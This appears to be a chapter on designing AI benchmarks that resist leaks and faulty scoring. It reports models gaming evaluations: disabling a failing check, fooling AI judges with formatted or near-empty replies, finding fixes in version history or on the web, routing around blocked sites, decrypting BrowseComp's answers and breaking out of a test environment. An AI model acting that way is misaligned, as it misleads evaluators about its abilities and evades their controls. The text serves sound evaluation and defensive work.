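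Leaving thinking out of the score, however, hides a large difference in cost. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 per game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game plus bonuses. The model learned from fewer moves than people did, but it was far less cost-efficient. ARC-AGI-3's leaderboard shows cost next to score for this reason, and a designer who wants to discourage heavy computation could also set a spending limit.

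### Which harness gives the fair score

OpenAI objected to the standard harness in July 2026, when GPT-5.6 Sol had an official score of 7.8%. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from its past moves and brief notes. It also deleted the oldest part of the record once the total passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old material instead. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

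OpenAI had an interest in the result, but the foundation's own later tests support the company's main point. GPT-6 Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at all six effort settings with the adapter, and between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard harness. The low scores therefore came largely from how the model had to store its reasoning, a constraint that human testers didn't face because they could remember what they had just been thinking.

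The case for the standard harness is that it treats every company's model alike. Each model gets the same information and has to decide what to write down for later. The foundation thinks a truly general AI should be able to solve the puzzles under those conditions. If companies use their own software, a difference in score may come from the software rather than the model, and outsiders can't inspect the hidden reasoning that the software preserves.

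According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet proposed banning harnesses that were built for ARC or contain knowledge of it. He would allow general settings if they are available to every customer and were not developed for the benchmark. He conceded that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons unequal, but thought this tolerable if testers report the settings and the cost.

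By that standard, the provider adapter is the better test of whether a model can learn an unfamiliar game, because it contains no help with the games and resembles the way people use the model. The standard harness is the better test of how well models manage with only their own notes. The foundation now publishes both scores. Readers comparing two models need to check that both scores come from the same setup. GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% with the provider adapter is well above Claude Fable 5.2's 81.2% with the standard harness, but Astra is about 11 points behind when both use the standard harness.

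## Writing rules and scoring that match the intended task

ARC-AGI-3's cap limits how much a lucky exploit can raise a score, but a designer also has to decide what counts as success. A scorer can accept a wrong attempt (a false pass) even when no answer has leaked and nobody has tampered with the test. This usually happens because the scorer checks for something that tends to accompany success, which a solver can produce without succeeding. Stricter checks reduce false passes, but they also reject more correct attempts.

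### A team that sacrificed its own players

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 points and the other gets nothing. In the iterated version, they play many rounds, so each can react to the other's earlier moves. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two tournaments of the iterated game between computer programs. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move, won both.

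The organisers of a 2004 revival made two changes. They added random errors to the moves, and they invited researchers to enter more than one program, with no limit. A group from the University of Southampton entered four teams of 28, which made up 112 of the 223 programs. Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007), in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament*, explain how their teams worked:

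1. Every member opened with a fixed sequence of moves, so that teammates could recognise each other. The group chose sequences that were still recognisable after a random error.
2. When an ordinary member met its team's leader, it cooperated for the rest of the game while the leader defected.
3. When an ordinary member met an outsider, it defected for the rest of the game.

Ignoring the opening moves and errors, a leader gets 1,000 points from each of its 27 followers over 200 rounds, while a rival gets at most 200 from each. The followers therefore put their leader at least 27 × 800 = 21,600 points ahead of a rival, before counting games against anyone else.

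One of the leaders won with 13% more points than its nearest competitor. The University of Southampton (2004) quoted a member of the group as saying that its solution "beats the standard tit-for-tat strategy". But the winning leader played tit-for-tat against outsiders, so its victory showed the benefit of teamwork without testing whether there is a better way to play a stranger.

The group broke no rule, since the organisers had invited multiple entries. Whether the result was a false pass depends on the target ability. If the tournament was supposed to find the best strategy against unknown opponents, as Axelrod's had been, the scoring was flawed because it worked only if every program played for itself.

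In 2005 the organisers limited each institution to 20 programs, and Southampton again won the league with random errors, by 5%. The limit was far too high, since in simulations by Rogers and colleagues, a team of three playing against 18 outsiders won 86% of such tournaments. Repeatedly eliminating the program with the lowest total raised this to 100%. The team's ordinary members gained more by cooperating with each other than they lost to their leader, so the outsiders were eliminated first.

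The organisers also ran a league with one program per entrant. In *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Slany and Kienreich describe suspecting that some very weak programs in this league were helping the winner, then deciding that this was probably a coincidence. They also prove that no general method can detect every colluding group. A safer design would count only games against opponents written by the organisers, so that a program could not raise another's score by sacrificing its own. The organisers would have to keep those opponents secret, or entrants would tune their programs to beat them.

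### Weak tests in programming contests

In a programming contest, the scorer runs each program on hidden inputs and compares its output with the right answers. Suppose the task is to find the largest number in a list. One contestant's program starts with zero as the largest number so far and replaces it each time it finds a bigger one. This works for any list that contains a positive number, but returns zero if every number is negative. If the tests include no such list, the scorer accepts the faulty program, and the contestant may never learn of the mistake.

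Such gaps are common. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), which describes an AI system that writes contest programs, estimates that the tests in its problem collection originally had a false-positive rate of 62%. Filtering the problems and adding tests made by altering existing inputs reduced the rate to 4%.

The contest site Codeforces rewards contestants for finding the gaps. A contestant who has solved a problem can give up the right to resubmit, read other people's programs for it and try to "hack" one by supplying an input that makes it fail. According to physics0523, a user of the site, a successful hack earns 100 points and a failed one costs 50. An attempt with probability p of succeeding is therefore worth making if

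100p − 50(1 − p) > 0

which means that p has to be more than one third. The penalty discourages people from submitting inputs at random. *Codehacks* (2025), a dataset of these attempts, counts 393,382 successful hacks. Another 39.2% of all attempts exposed no error, and 15.4% used an input that the problem didn't allow.

A contest that accepts tests from the public also needs to reject invalid inputs, and its check for them can be wrong too. *CodeHacker* (2026) describes an AI agent that writes tests to break contest programs. Before it starts, the agent tries to make its own input checker accept illegal inputs or reject unusual legal ones.

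After most contests, Codeforces gives contestants in its top division a week to break any solution, including the official ones. It permanently adds every successful test to the problem. Practice solutions that fail a new test lose their accepted status, but solutions from the contest itself keep theirs. The European Junior Olympiad in Informatics' *Contest Rules* allow new test data after a contest only if the original data differed significantly from what the organisers had intended.

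### Checking the effect but not the cause

AI benchmarks for programming have the same weakness. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs from open-source Python software. A model gets the code and a description of the bug, and the scorer runs tests on the code after the model has edited it. CAISI found that OpenAI's o4-mini had passed 5 of 498 tasks without properly repairing the software. In one, a check in the code was failing because some keys and values overlapped. The bug report suggested removing the duplicates, but the model disabled the check.

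CAISI found no repairs like this from the other four models it examined, although o3 looked up the published fix in two tasks. Honest but incomplete repairs seem to be a bigger problem. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, cite earlier research in which agents passed 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified with incorrect code. These false passes made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong.

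In CVE-Bench, an agent has to attack a server by exploiting a specific known vulnerability. The scorer checks for an effect on the server, such as a new file or a crash, but not whether the vulnerability caused it. One task required a specially written request to send the server into an endless loop. GPT-4o instead flooded the server with data until it stopped responding. This is a real kind of attack, but it works on many servers and requires no understanding of the vulnerability. At least five models got around the intended vulnerability in at least one of CAISI's 15 tasks. Several often did so in the same tasks, which suggests that the tasks were at fault.

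The benchmark's developers have since tightened two other checks. Zhu, Kellermann and Kang explain in *CVE-Bench v2.0* that nine tasks required the agent to extract information from a database by timing its responses. The scorer looked in the database's log for a command that causes a delay, but the log also recorded commands the database never ran. Agents now have to produce data from a particular column, which lowered their success rates by up to 32.5%.

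In three other tasks, the agent had to make a web application contact a forbidden server. The scorer recorded any contact with that server, including contact from the agent itself. The developers noticed the problem because an agent based on GPT-4o, a fairly weak model for such work, kept succeeding at a complex task. After they restricted the server to traffic from the web application, success rates fell by up to 10%.

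### An agent that does nothing

In τ-bench, an agent deals with customers of an airline or a shop, and the scorer then compares the company's database with the expected result. Some customers ask for things the company's policy forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the booking, apply the policy and refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. An agent that sends only empty replies passes this check too, because it also changes nothing in the database.

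Zhu and colleagues report that these impossible requests make up 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks. An agent that does nothing passes all of them, so on the airline tasks it outscores an agent based on GPT-4o, which scored 35%.

That doesn't make GPT-4o the worse agent. It must have failed some of the impossible requests, presumably by making changes it should have refused, because passing them all would have given it at least 38%. But it also completed some requests that the do-nothing agent can't. Separate scores for refusing and acting would have made this clear, but the total combines them.

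The designer could also pair each impossible request with a permitted one and give credit only when the agent handles both correctly, so an agent that does nothing would score zero. Requiring the agent to state the correct reason for a refusal would also work, provided the scorer can recognise that reason in the agent's own words.

Scorers that search replies for specific text have a related weakness. An agent that recites the entire database passes another 2% of the airline tasks because its reply is bound to contain that text. In WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, an AI judge accepted an empty reply whenever the expected answer was "N/A". Running one agent that does nothing and another that lists everything takes little effort and can reveal these faults before anyone relies on the scores.

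### Replies that fool an AI judge

When a program can't compare answers exactly, designers often use an AI model as the judge. The judge has to read the solver's reply, so the reply can influence the verdict in ways unrelated to its quality.

AlpacaEval 2.0 used a 2023 version of GPT-4 to judge which of two models responded better to each of 805 instructions. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) entered a "null model" that gave the same irrelevant answer every time. Answers that only praised themselves won less than 1% of comparisons. An answer formatted to resemble the judge's own instructions won 76.9%, and 86.5% after the benchmark's length adjustment, which favoured it because it was short. The best verified real model had an adjusted win rate of 57.5%. The judge had failed to distinguish the instructions it should follow from the text it should mark.

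Solvers can also find such weaknesses without anyone planning an attack. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, noticed the problem when a training run collapsed. The model had stopped solving problems and wrote only opening phrases such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." The LLM judge kept accepting these, even though it had the correct answer for comparison.

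Zhao and colleagues then gave several judge models ten nearly empty replies, some of them only a punctuation mark. On a set of questions from many subjects, Llama 3 70B accepted these replies 66.2% of the time on average, and GPT-4o accepted them 10.4% of the time. OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 4 averaged below 1%, though Claude 4 accepted one phrase in 4.1% of cases. The researchers also trained a small judge on ordinary examples and 20,000 opening sentences labelled as wrong. It accepted none of the ten replies on the same set of questions.

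Better models have made the crudest tricks less effective, but judges remain unreliable in other ways. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) found that no configuration it tested was robust throughout, and that small changes in formatting or wording could affect verdicts.

AI judges can also be too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two people checked an AI judge's marks for GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. The judge had wrongly accepted 0.9% of the answers and wrongly rejected 10.8%, in some cases because a correct answer lacked detail. GPT-4o scored 62.1% under the AI judge and 72.0% under the human markers.

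### Tests that reject correct code

The best-documented case of overly strict scoring is SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark on which o4-mini passed by disabling a check. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in at least 59.4% of the problems, mostly tests that rejected working code.

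In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow: they required details of the original programmer's solution. One test file imported a function called `get_annotation`, which wasn't mentioned in the problem description, so a model that fixed the bug without creating a function with that name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for features that weren't in the description. One description covered a single bug, but the tests came from a repair that had fixed three. Another 5.1% of the problems had other faults.

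These percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI had picked problems that its model struggled with. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, or 16.4% of all 500. A model that failed all 82 could score no more than 83.6%, and the best reported score at the time was 80.9%. Three experts had reviewed every problem before the benchmark's release to remove faults like these. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page mentions an earlier estimate that 5–10% of the problems had errors, and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

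Narrow tests can also reward memory. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one problem required a parameter that the description didn't clearly specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned about the parameter from the software's release notes. A skilled programmer who had never seen the original fix would probably have failed. OpenAI found that all the leading models it tested had been trained on some of the problems and solutions. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

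τ-bench has similar faults. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the airline tasks warns that 24 of the 50 have known problems. Some answer keys require the agent to cancel flights that the policy says it must not cancel, so an agent that follows the policy fails. *SABER* (2025), which introduced a corrected version of τ-bench, found shop tasks that tell the agent to use "the credit card" for a customer who has several.

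### Weighing false passes against false fails

A designer can often make a scorer stricter or more lenient by changing one setting. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied AI judges that estimate the probability that a short factual answer is correct, without seeing the right answer. A judge accepts an answer if its estimate is above a chosen threshold.

The table applies the error rates they measured for one judge, Qwen3.5-9B, to 1,000 answers, of which 830 are right. The last column shows how large a true 10-percentage-point gap between two solvers would appear.

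| Threshold | False passes | False fails | Reported score | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 83 | 108 | 80.5% | 3.8 points |
| 0.798 | 31 | 216 | 64.5% | 5.6 points |
| 0.940 | 10 | 349 | 49.1% | 5.2 points |
| 0.982 | 3 | 465 | 36.8% | 4.2 points |

The lowest threshold gives a score close to the true 83%, but only because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. It is the worst of the four for comparing solvers. To see why, let t be the share of answers that are truly right, f the share of right answers that the judge rejects, and p the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The reported score is

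s = t(1 − f) + (1 − t)p

If f and p are the same for two solvers, the difference between their reported scores is the true difference multiplied by (1 − f − p). At the lowest threshold, f is 0.13 and p is 0.49, so only 38% of the true difference remains. At the second threshold, f is 0.26 and p is 0.18, and 56% remains. A designer who has measured both error rates can also work out the true score:

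t = (s − p)/(1 − f − p)

For the second threshold this gives (0.645 − 0.18)/0.56, or 83%. The correction fails if the judge treats the two solvers differently, for example by favouring one solver's writing style.

The right balance also depends on how often solvers succeed. If only 10 of 1,000 attempts are right, a scorer that accepts 2% of the wrong ones produces about 20 false passes, twice the number of real successes. A benchmark of very hard problems therefore needs a strict scorer. When most attempts are right, as on SWE-bench Verified, false fails can distort the results more than false passes.

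False fails can also harm a model trained on the scores. Yue and Vance used the strictest setting in the table to train a version of Llama to say "I don't know" when unsure. The training questions included 12 about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that the model could already answer. The judge rejected 11 of these correct answers. After training, the model refused to answer 98% of new questions of this kind that it had got right before training. This change was not visible in its overall accuracy or refusal rate. A designer who checks a scorer's errors should therefore look at each type of question separately.

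Moving a threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Better evidence or clearer instructions can avoid this tradeoff. Requiring data from a particular column made it harder to pass CVE-Bench's timing tasks by accident, without rejecting agents that had gained access to the database. Naming `get_annotation` in the problem description would have prevented false fails without passing any faulty code.

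### Stating only the rules that evaluators will enforce

Instructions can prevent errors that the scorer would otherwise make. Epoch AI tells models working on SWE-bench Verified not to modify the tests, even though the scorer uses its own copies. Without this instruction, a model might sensibly rename part of the program and update the tests to match. Its code would work but fail the original tests.

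After finding the problems with CVE-Bench, CAISI rewrote its instructions:

| Action | Old instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Downloading the target software's source code | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Looking up attacks on the vulnerability or analyses of it | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Causing the effect without using the vulnerability | Not mentioned | Counts as a failure |

The old instructions told agents to use only the information, files and machines they had received. This ruled out downloading the source code, which human security researchers often do and which CAISI considered reasonable, so agents that obeyed were at a disadvantage to those that didn't. The old instructions also didn't require agents to use the named vulnerability, so flooding the server broke no stated rule. The new version says that if an agent causes the effect some other way, the task will end "but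 your attempt will be judged a failure".

CAISI recommends stating "all and only the rules that evaluators intend to enforce". Suppose two models can each solve 50% of the tasks unaided and 70% if they look things up. The instructions forbid looking things up, but nobody checks. A model that obeys scores 50% and one that doesn't scores 70%, so the benchmark measures obedience and ranks the less obedient model first. If the evaluator drops the rule, both can score 70%. If the evaluator enforces it, breaking it no longer raises a model's score. Enforcing a rule without stating it is also unfair, because a model can fail for doing something the instructions seemed to allow.

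The most reliable way to enforce a rule is to make breaking it useless. SWE-bench's scorer restores the original tests before marking an attempt, and CAISI found that models that edited the tests gained nothing. The rule about using the named vulnerability is harder to enforce because the scorer checks only the effect on the server. For rules like this, CAISI suggests having people read the records of suspicious attempts if violations are rare, and adding an AI judge to the scoring if they are common. Clear rules also help, since CAISI's automatic review of its records raised fewer false alarms once the instructions had improved.

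The organisers of the 2004 Prisoner's Dilemma tournament stated no limit on entries. Slany and Kienreich submitted more than 10,000 copies of one program, after what they took as encouragement from an organiser, but the organisers let only one copy play, while all 112 of Southampton's programs took part. A published limit would have prevented that dispute. However, Slany and Kienreich also entered some programs under an invented name, apparently without the organisers noticing, so a limit of 20 programs per institution would restrain only honest entrants unless somebody checked who was behind each entry.

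## Keeping answers and scoring code out of the solver's reach

A designer doesn't need to enforce a rule against looking up the answer if the solver has no way to reach it. This is harder to arrange than it sounds, because the answer usually exists in several places and the designer may know of only one. Seeing the scoring code can also help a solver nearly as much as seeing the answer. Designers need to keep four things away from the solver, and all four have leaked in practice:

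- Reference answers. CAISI accidentally left the secret string for one of its Cybench hacking challenges in a configuration file. Agents could open the file, and they found the string.
- Later versions of the material. A task that uses an old copy of a program may come with a record of everything its programmers changed afterwards.
- Published write-ups. People who solve a puzzle or fix a bug often explain online how they did it.
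- Scoring code. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, cites a METR test in which GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to uncover a task's hidden tests.

### Why tests built from past events leak

Many benchmarks reuse real events. SWE-bench, for instance, uses bugs that programmers have already fixed, so its designers don't have to invent a realistic problem or a working answer. But the fix is in the project's current code, in every recent release and often in copies on other websites. To put a solver in the position of the programmer who first tackled the bug, the designer has to remove everything that came later.

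Even a small trace of an existing solution can give the solver a hint. In a SWE-bench Multilingual task, an agent tried to reproduce a 2019 bug in the program jq. It used the test machine's copy of jq, but the designers had set up the machine after the bug was fixed, so the bug didn't appear. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that the agent concluded somebody had already solved the problem, and was then more inclined to search for the fix than to work one out.

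Even if a test's questions are private, a model may have seen the answers in training. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) list five ways answers can reach a model, and argue that a held-out set (tasks kept secret until scoring) prevents only one of them. For example, a private test in clinical genetics may take its questions from published case reports that the model was trained on. Similarly, a model asked to predict a discovery from older evidence may have been trained on texts that announce it.

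A model without internet access can still use what it learned in training. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) found that SWE-bench scores fell by 6.0% to 14.4% when researchers removed familiar features of the projects' code. Part of each score therefore seems to have come from recognising the project, although the altered code may also have been harder to work with.

### Later code in the version history

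A software project's version history records every change to its files. SWE-bench sets up each task by restoring a project's files to their state just before a bug was fixed. Until users noticed the problem in 2025, the history that came with those files could still contain later changes, including the fix. CAISI then searched its own records and found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had looked at later changes in some tasks, but never at the fix for the bug it was working on.

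The leak had a larger effect on the coding model IQuest-Coder-V1. Its developer, IQuestLab, claimed a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified, but researchers then found that the model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the version history. The technical review *IQuest-Coder-V1* explains that IQuestLab had used outdated test environments and published a corrected score of 76.2% after repeating the test in the official environment.

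The correction is much smaller than the number of copied answers. A score of 81.4% on 500 tasks is 407 correct answers, of which about 100 were copied. The corrected score is 381, or 26 fewer. If nothing else changed between the two runs, the model could solve about three quarters of the copied tasks without the leak. Counting copied answers therefore shows how often a model used a leak, but not how much the leak raised its score.

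How much agents use the history also depends on their instructions. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) compared two versions of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder benchmark of the same kind, one with the full history and one without later changes. When the prompt told two Qwen models to inspect the history, they scored 17% and 21% higher on the version with the full history. The difference was much smaller without that prompt. An evaluator who sees little copying with one prompt therefore can't assume that the leak is harmless with another.

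### What Poolside found after closing the first leak

Poolside, a company that develops coding models, discovered the leak in SWE-bench Pro when the score of a model in training jumped by 20% over a weekend, to about 64% (Adams, Patankar and Martin, *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*). That score would have put the model first on the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models, but its scores on other benchmarks showed no similar jump. The model had been finding the fixes in the version history.

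After removing the later history, Adams and colleagues kept reading the records of what the model did and found that it was now looking for the original project on GitHub, where most of these projects keep their code. Blocking GitHub caused problems because the software that set up and scored the tasks needed the site. Programmers also have good reasons to visit it, such as reading the code of other software their project uses.

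When GitHub was blocked, agents searched web archives, other code-hosting sites and software package registries. Many of these searches failed, but Adams and colleagues concluded that as long as an agent has network access, there will always be some leaked solution for it to find.

Some searches were not clearly shortcuts. In one Terminal-Bench task about computer graphics, an agent found a short published program that had inspired the task but was not its solution. Programmers normally look for similar solved problems, so whether this was acceptable depends on which ability the task is meant to measure. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 more clearly took a shortcut in a task that asks for the moves a player makes in a video of the text game Zork. It searched a speedrunning site for a list of the moves. The evaluators couldn't just cut off the agent's internet access, because it had to download the video.

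### Looking up answers on the web

In the records it searched in 2025, CAISI found only a few cases of models successfully looking up published answers. Cybench's challenges come from past hacking contests, and contestants often publish their solutions. Only GPT-5 and o3 got answers from these write-ups, GPT-5 three times and o3 once. CAISI gives the rate as 0.3% of all Cybench attempts, but that includes many attempts by models that never found an answer this way. On SWE-bench Verified, the only successful lookups were two by o3, each of a published fix.

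Lookups were far more common in a test published in June 2026. Jain, who works at the AI coding company Cursor, used an AI auditor to examine 731 attempts at SWE-bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. The model had found the fix on the web in 57% of the attempts and in the version history in 9%. The auditor classified 63% of the model's successful answers as retrieved. CAISI used a different benchmark, so the two sets of figures don't measure a trend, but they show that a low rate for one model is weak evidence of a low rate for the next.

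When Cursor hid the version history and restricted internet access, the model's score on SWE-bench Pro fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. As with IQuest-Coder, the model could apparently solve about three quarters of the tasks for which it had looked up the answer. The same restrictions changed the ranking on SWE-bench Multilingual:

| Model | Standard harness | Restricted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% |
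| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.0% | 75.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% |

The last three models rank in the opposite order under the restrictions, though GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are too close to rank confidently. The restrictions also reduce the gap between the two Claude models from 14.8 points to 6.0, so more than half of the newer model's apparent advantage depended on the open history and internet. Some of that may have been legitimate help from the web, which the restricted harness also blocks. Cursor has a commercial interest in these comparisons, but the score of its own model, Composer 2.5, fell more than any other model's on SWE-bench Pro.

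### Benchmark answers on a hosting site

Search can also lead an agent to the benchmark itself. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) studied three of Perplexity's search agents. For about 3% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert questions, the agents found a copy of the question and its answer on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. In one case the agent worked out its own answer, saw that the published one was different and submitted that instead.

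When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions dropped by about 15%. NIST reports this drop without mentioning that it applies only to those questions. If the 15% means percentage points, accuracy on the whole exam fell by only about half a point (3% of questions × 15 points). This could still change the order of two closely matched models.

Answers could also have come from sites other than Hugging Face. Han and colleagues also limited searches to pages from before each benchmark's release. Scores on two of the three benchmarks fell, though they stayed well above the scores without any search. Pages published later had evidently helped, but some may have contained useful knowledge rather than copied answers. The date filter was also unreliable for pages without a recorded date. On the third benchmark, GPQA, search made little difference, probably because the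 models could already answer most of the questions.

An agent can get an unfair advantage without finding the whole answer. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three levels of leak. In the mildest, the search results contain a link that reveals the benchmark's name or a question's number. In the second, a page gives background on the question that greatly narrows the search. In the worst, a page contains both the question and the answer. A designer who checks only for exact answers in the pages an agent visited will miss the first two levels.

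### BrowseComp and the encrypted answers

BrowseComp tests whether an agent can find obscure information online, so evaluators can't run it offline. Its designers encrypted the answers, but the decryption program and password were public. The encryption kept readable answers out of search results, but the designers apparently hadn't expected an agent to identify the test and decrypt the answers.

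In early 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 had decrypted the answers to a benchmark it was being tested on. After a long unsuccessful search, the model inferred that its question might come from a benchmark. The Decoder reports that it went through a list of known benchmarks, ruled one out after checking 122 of its questions, and eventually identified BrowseComp. It found the encrypted answers and the password, and wrote a program to decrypt the answers. Rogero reports that Anthropic documented two successful attempts to recover the answers and sixteen failed ones.

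These attempts barely affected the model's score. Anthropic found 11 questions that a multi-agent version had solved in unintended ways. When it blocked the leaks and reran those questions, the model still got 8 right. Losing the other three lowered its score from 86.81% to 86.57%. The episode matters more as a warning about encryption, because anyone who found the password could decrypt BrowseComp's answers. A designer who encrypts the answers should keep the password off the internet and decrypt them only on a machine that the agent can't use.

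### Answers that entrants bring with them

An evaluator can seal the test environment and still let an answer in with the contestant. On Terminal-Bench's leaderboard, developers submit results from their own harnesses, which may contain instructions, notes and other files. Terminal-Bench lists three harnesses that contained or fetched material they shouldn't have:

- OB-1 had encrypted solutions stored in its program. The team removed it from the leaderboard, and its developer apologised publicly.
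- Pilot uploaded each task's tests at the start of an attempt, so the agent could see the scoring code. Its developer called this an accident, and the team invited it to resubmit.
- ForgeCode began each attempt by writing a file of notes for its agent, and in several attempts that file included a solution.

ForgeCode was first on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard, with 81.8%, when an audit by DebugML found the answers in its file. Replacing the attempts that used them lowered the score to about 71.7%, which would have put ForgeCode 14th because the top scores were close together.

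DebugML treated the answers as a leak in the developer's harness, while the Terminal-Bench team found that the agent had downloaded them from the web. The difference affects the penalty, because Terminal-Bench removes a submission if its developer supplied information about specific tasks, but gives only the affected attempts a zero if the agent found a solution by itself. The team scored ForgeCode's attempts as zero. The distinction doesn't matter to anyone using the leaderboard to judge the agent's ability, since the score was too high either way.

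An evaluator can prevent most leaks of this kind by supplying the harness that every model runs in. But then it can't compare harnesses, which Terminal-Bench's leaderboard is partly meant to do. A compromise is to accept outside harnesses and run them on tasks their developers haven't seen, although an agent with internet access may still be able to look up the solutions.

### Choosing what to block

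Each way of closing a leak also takes something away from honest solvers or from people who want to check the results.

| Measure | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Working fully offline | Looking up answers on the web | The solver can't consult documentation or install software |
| Allowing approved sites only | Most web lookups | Somebody has to check every site, and one may still contain an answer |
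| Pruning the version history | Copying later fixes from the project | Deleting too much removes records that programmers normally use |
| Hiding the tests | Writing code that fits only the tests | The solver may miss a requirement that the task description leaves out |
| Keeping answers secret | Looking them up or training on them | Outsiders can't find mistakes in them |

For tasks that solvers can complete with the files they have, the benefits of working offline usually outweigh the drawbacks. Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified this way, installing each task's required software in advance, blocking the network and removing all history after the date of the bug report. CAISI also decided to run its coding tests fully offline after seeing how models had used the internet. It allows package installation and a list of approved sites in its hacking tests, because models had used the web there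 for legitimate purposes, such as reading manuals and consulting a database of factored numbers.

A list of approved sites is safer than a list of blocked ones, because agents often find a site that nobody thought to block. Rogero cites a report by Qwen's developers, who blocked certain actions on GitHub and saw agents try other commands to get around the block. But an approved site can also expose the answer. Cursor's restricted harness lets agents install packages from registries, and CAISI had earlier caught o3 installing the latest version of a program from such a registry to read the fix. Jain therefore calls the control "best-effort". The designer could offer only package versions from before the fix, or install the packages in advance, as Epoch AI does.

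Designers face a similar choice between deleting all of the code's history and deleting only later changes. Cursor deletes the whole history before the agent starts and restores it for scoring. This is simple and thorough, but the agent loses the old changes, which programmers often read to understand why code is written as it is. Deleting only later changes keeps that information but is easier to get wrong. SWE-bench Multilingual deleted other lines of development but left labels attached to later versions, and the solution could leak through them.

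Telling the agent not to look for the answer doesn't replace any of these measures, though it is easy to do. Poolside added a rule against using online solutions or copying from the version history, and cheating fell but didn't stop. Angulo and colleagues don't count such instructions as a control, because the evaluator would be relying on the solver to vouch for the validity of its own test. The rule is still useful where a leak can't be closed, because evaluators can then fairly fail an attempt that breaks it.

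Isolation can also fail, as it did in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke out of their test environment during a security evaluation. In *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) recommend giving the agent no access rights to the location of the answers. They also suggest planting canaries there, which are random values that an honest solver would have no reason to see. If an agent repeats one, it has reached material it shouldn't have, and the evaluator can't trust its score. An agent can still read an answer without repeating the canary next to it, so a canary's absence from the output doesn't prove that the answers stayed secret.

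### Secrecy and outside checks

Keeping a test secret makes it harder to prepare for, but it also makes errors in the test harder to correct. If outsiders had been able to read FrontierMath's problems, they could have found some of the errors that its reviewers missed. By contrast, SWE-bench's leaderboard publishes transcripts, the full records of what agents did, so when users discovered the version-history leak, they could check the transcripts to see which results it had affected. IQuestLab's *IQuest-Coder-V1* page also offers the transcripts behind the corrected score.

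Secrecy also means that outsiders have to trust the people who run the test. Cursor prefers its own benchmark, CursorBench, because it uses code that isn't public, so agents can use the web as they would at work without finding the fixes there. That is an advantage over a sealed version of SWE-bench. But Cursor also sells a model that it scores on CursorBench, and outsiders can't check whether the tasks happen to suit that model.

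The designer can get some of the benefits of both by publishing part of the test. Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks, and the designer picks 100 at random to publish with their answers. If a model scores 80% on the public tasks and 70% on the secret ones, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.8 × 0.2/100 + 0.7 × 0.3/400) ≈ 0.046

or 4.6 percentage points. The 10-point gap is about 2.2 standard errors, which is fairly good evidence that the public answers helped. Outsiders can meanwhile examine the 100 public tasks for faults that the secret ones probably share. This works only if the designer chooses the public tasks at random. In ARC-AGI-3 the public games are easier by design, so a higher score on them is no sign of a leak.

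CAISI similarly suggests sharing transcripts from a representative set of tasks and keeping the rest private. It also suggests giving out solutions only on request, so that reviewers can use them but web crawlers can't easily collect them. Either way, the secret part of the test will become less protected as more people handle it.

Another option is to publish the method that produces the tasks instead of the tasks themselves. Angulo and colleagues recommend this because anyone can then generate a fresh set and repeat the test. But developers can also use the method to generate practice material, so publishing it protects against memorised answers better than against practice. For security benchmarks, Abdelnabi and colleagues propose keeping some tasks fixed, so that results from different years remain comparable, and regularly adding others based on recent discoveries. New tasks have had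 less time to leak, but somebody has to keep writing and checking them.

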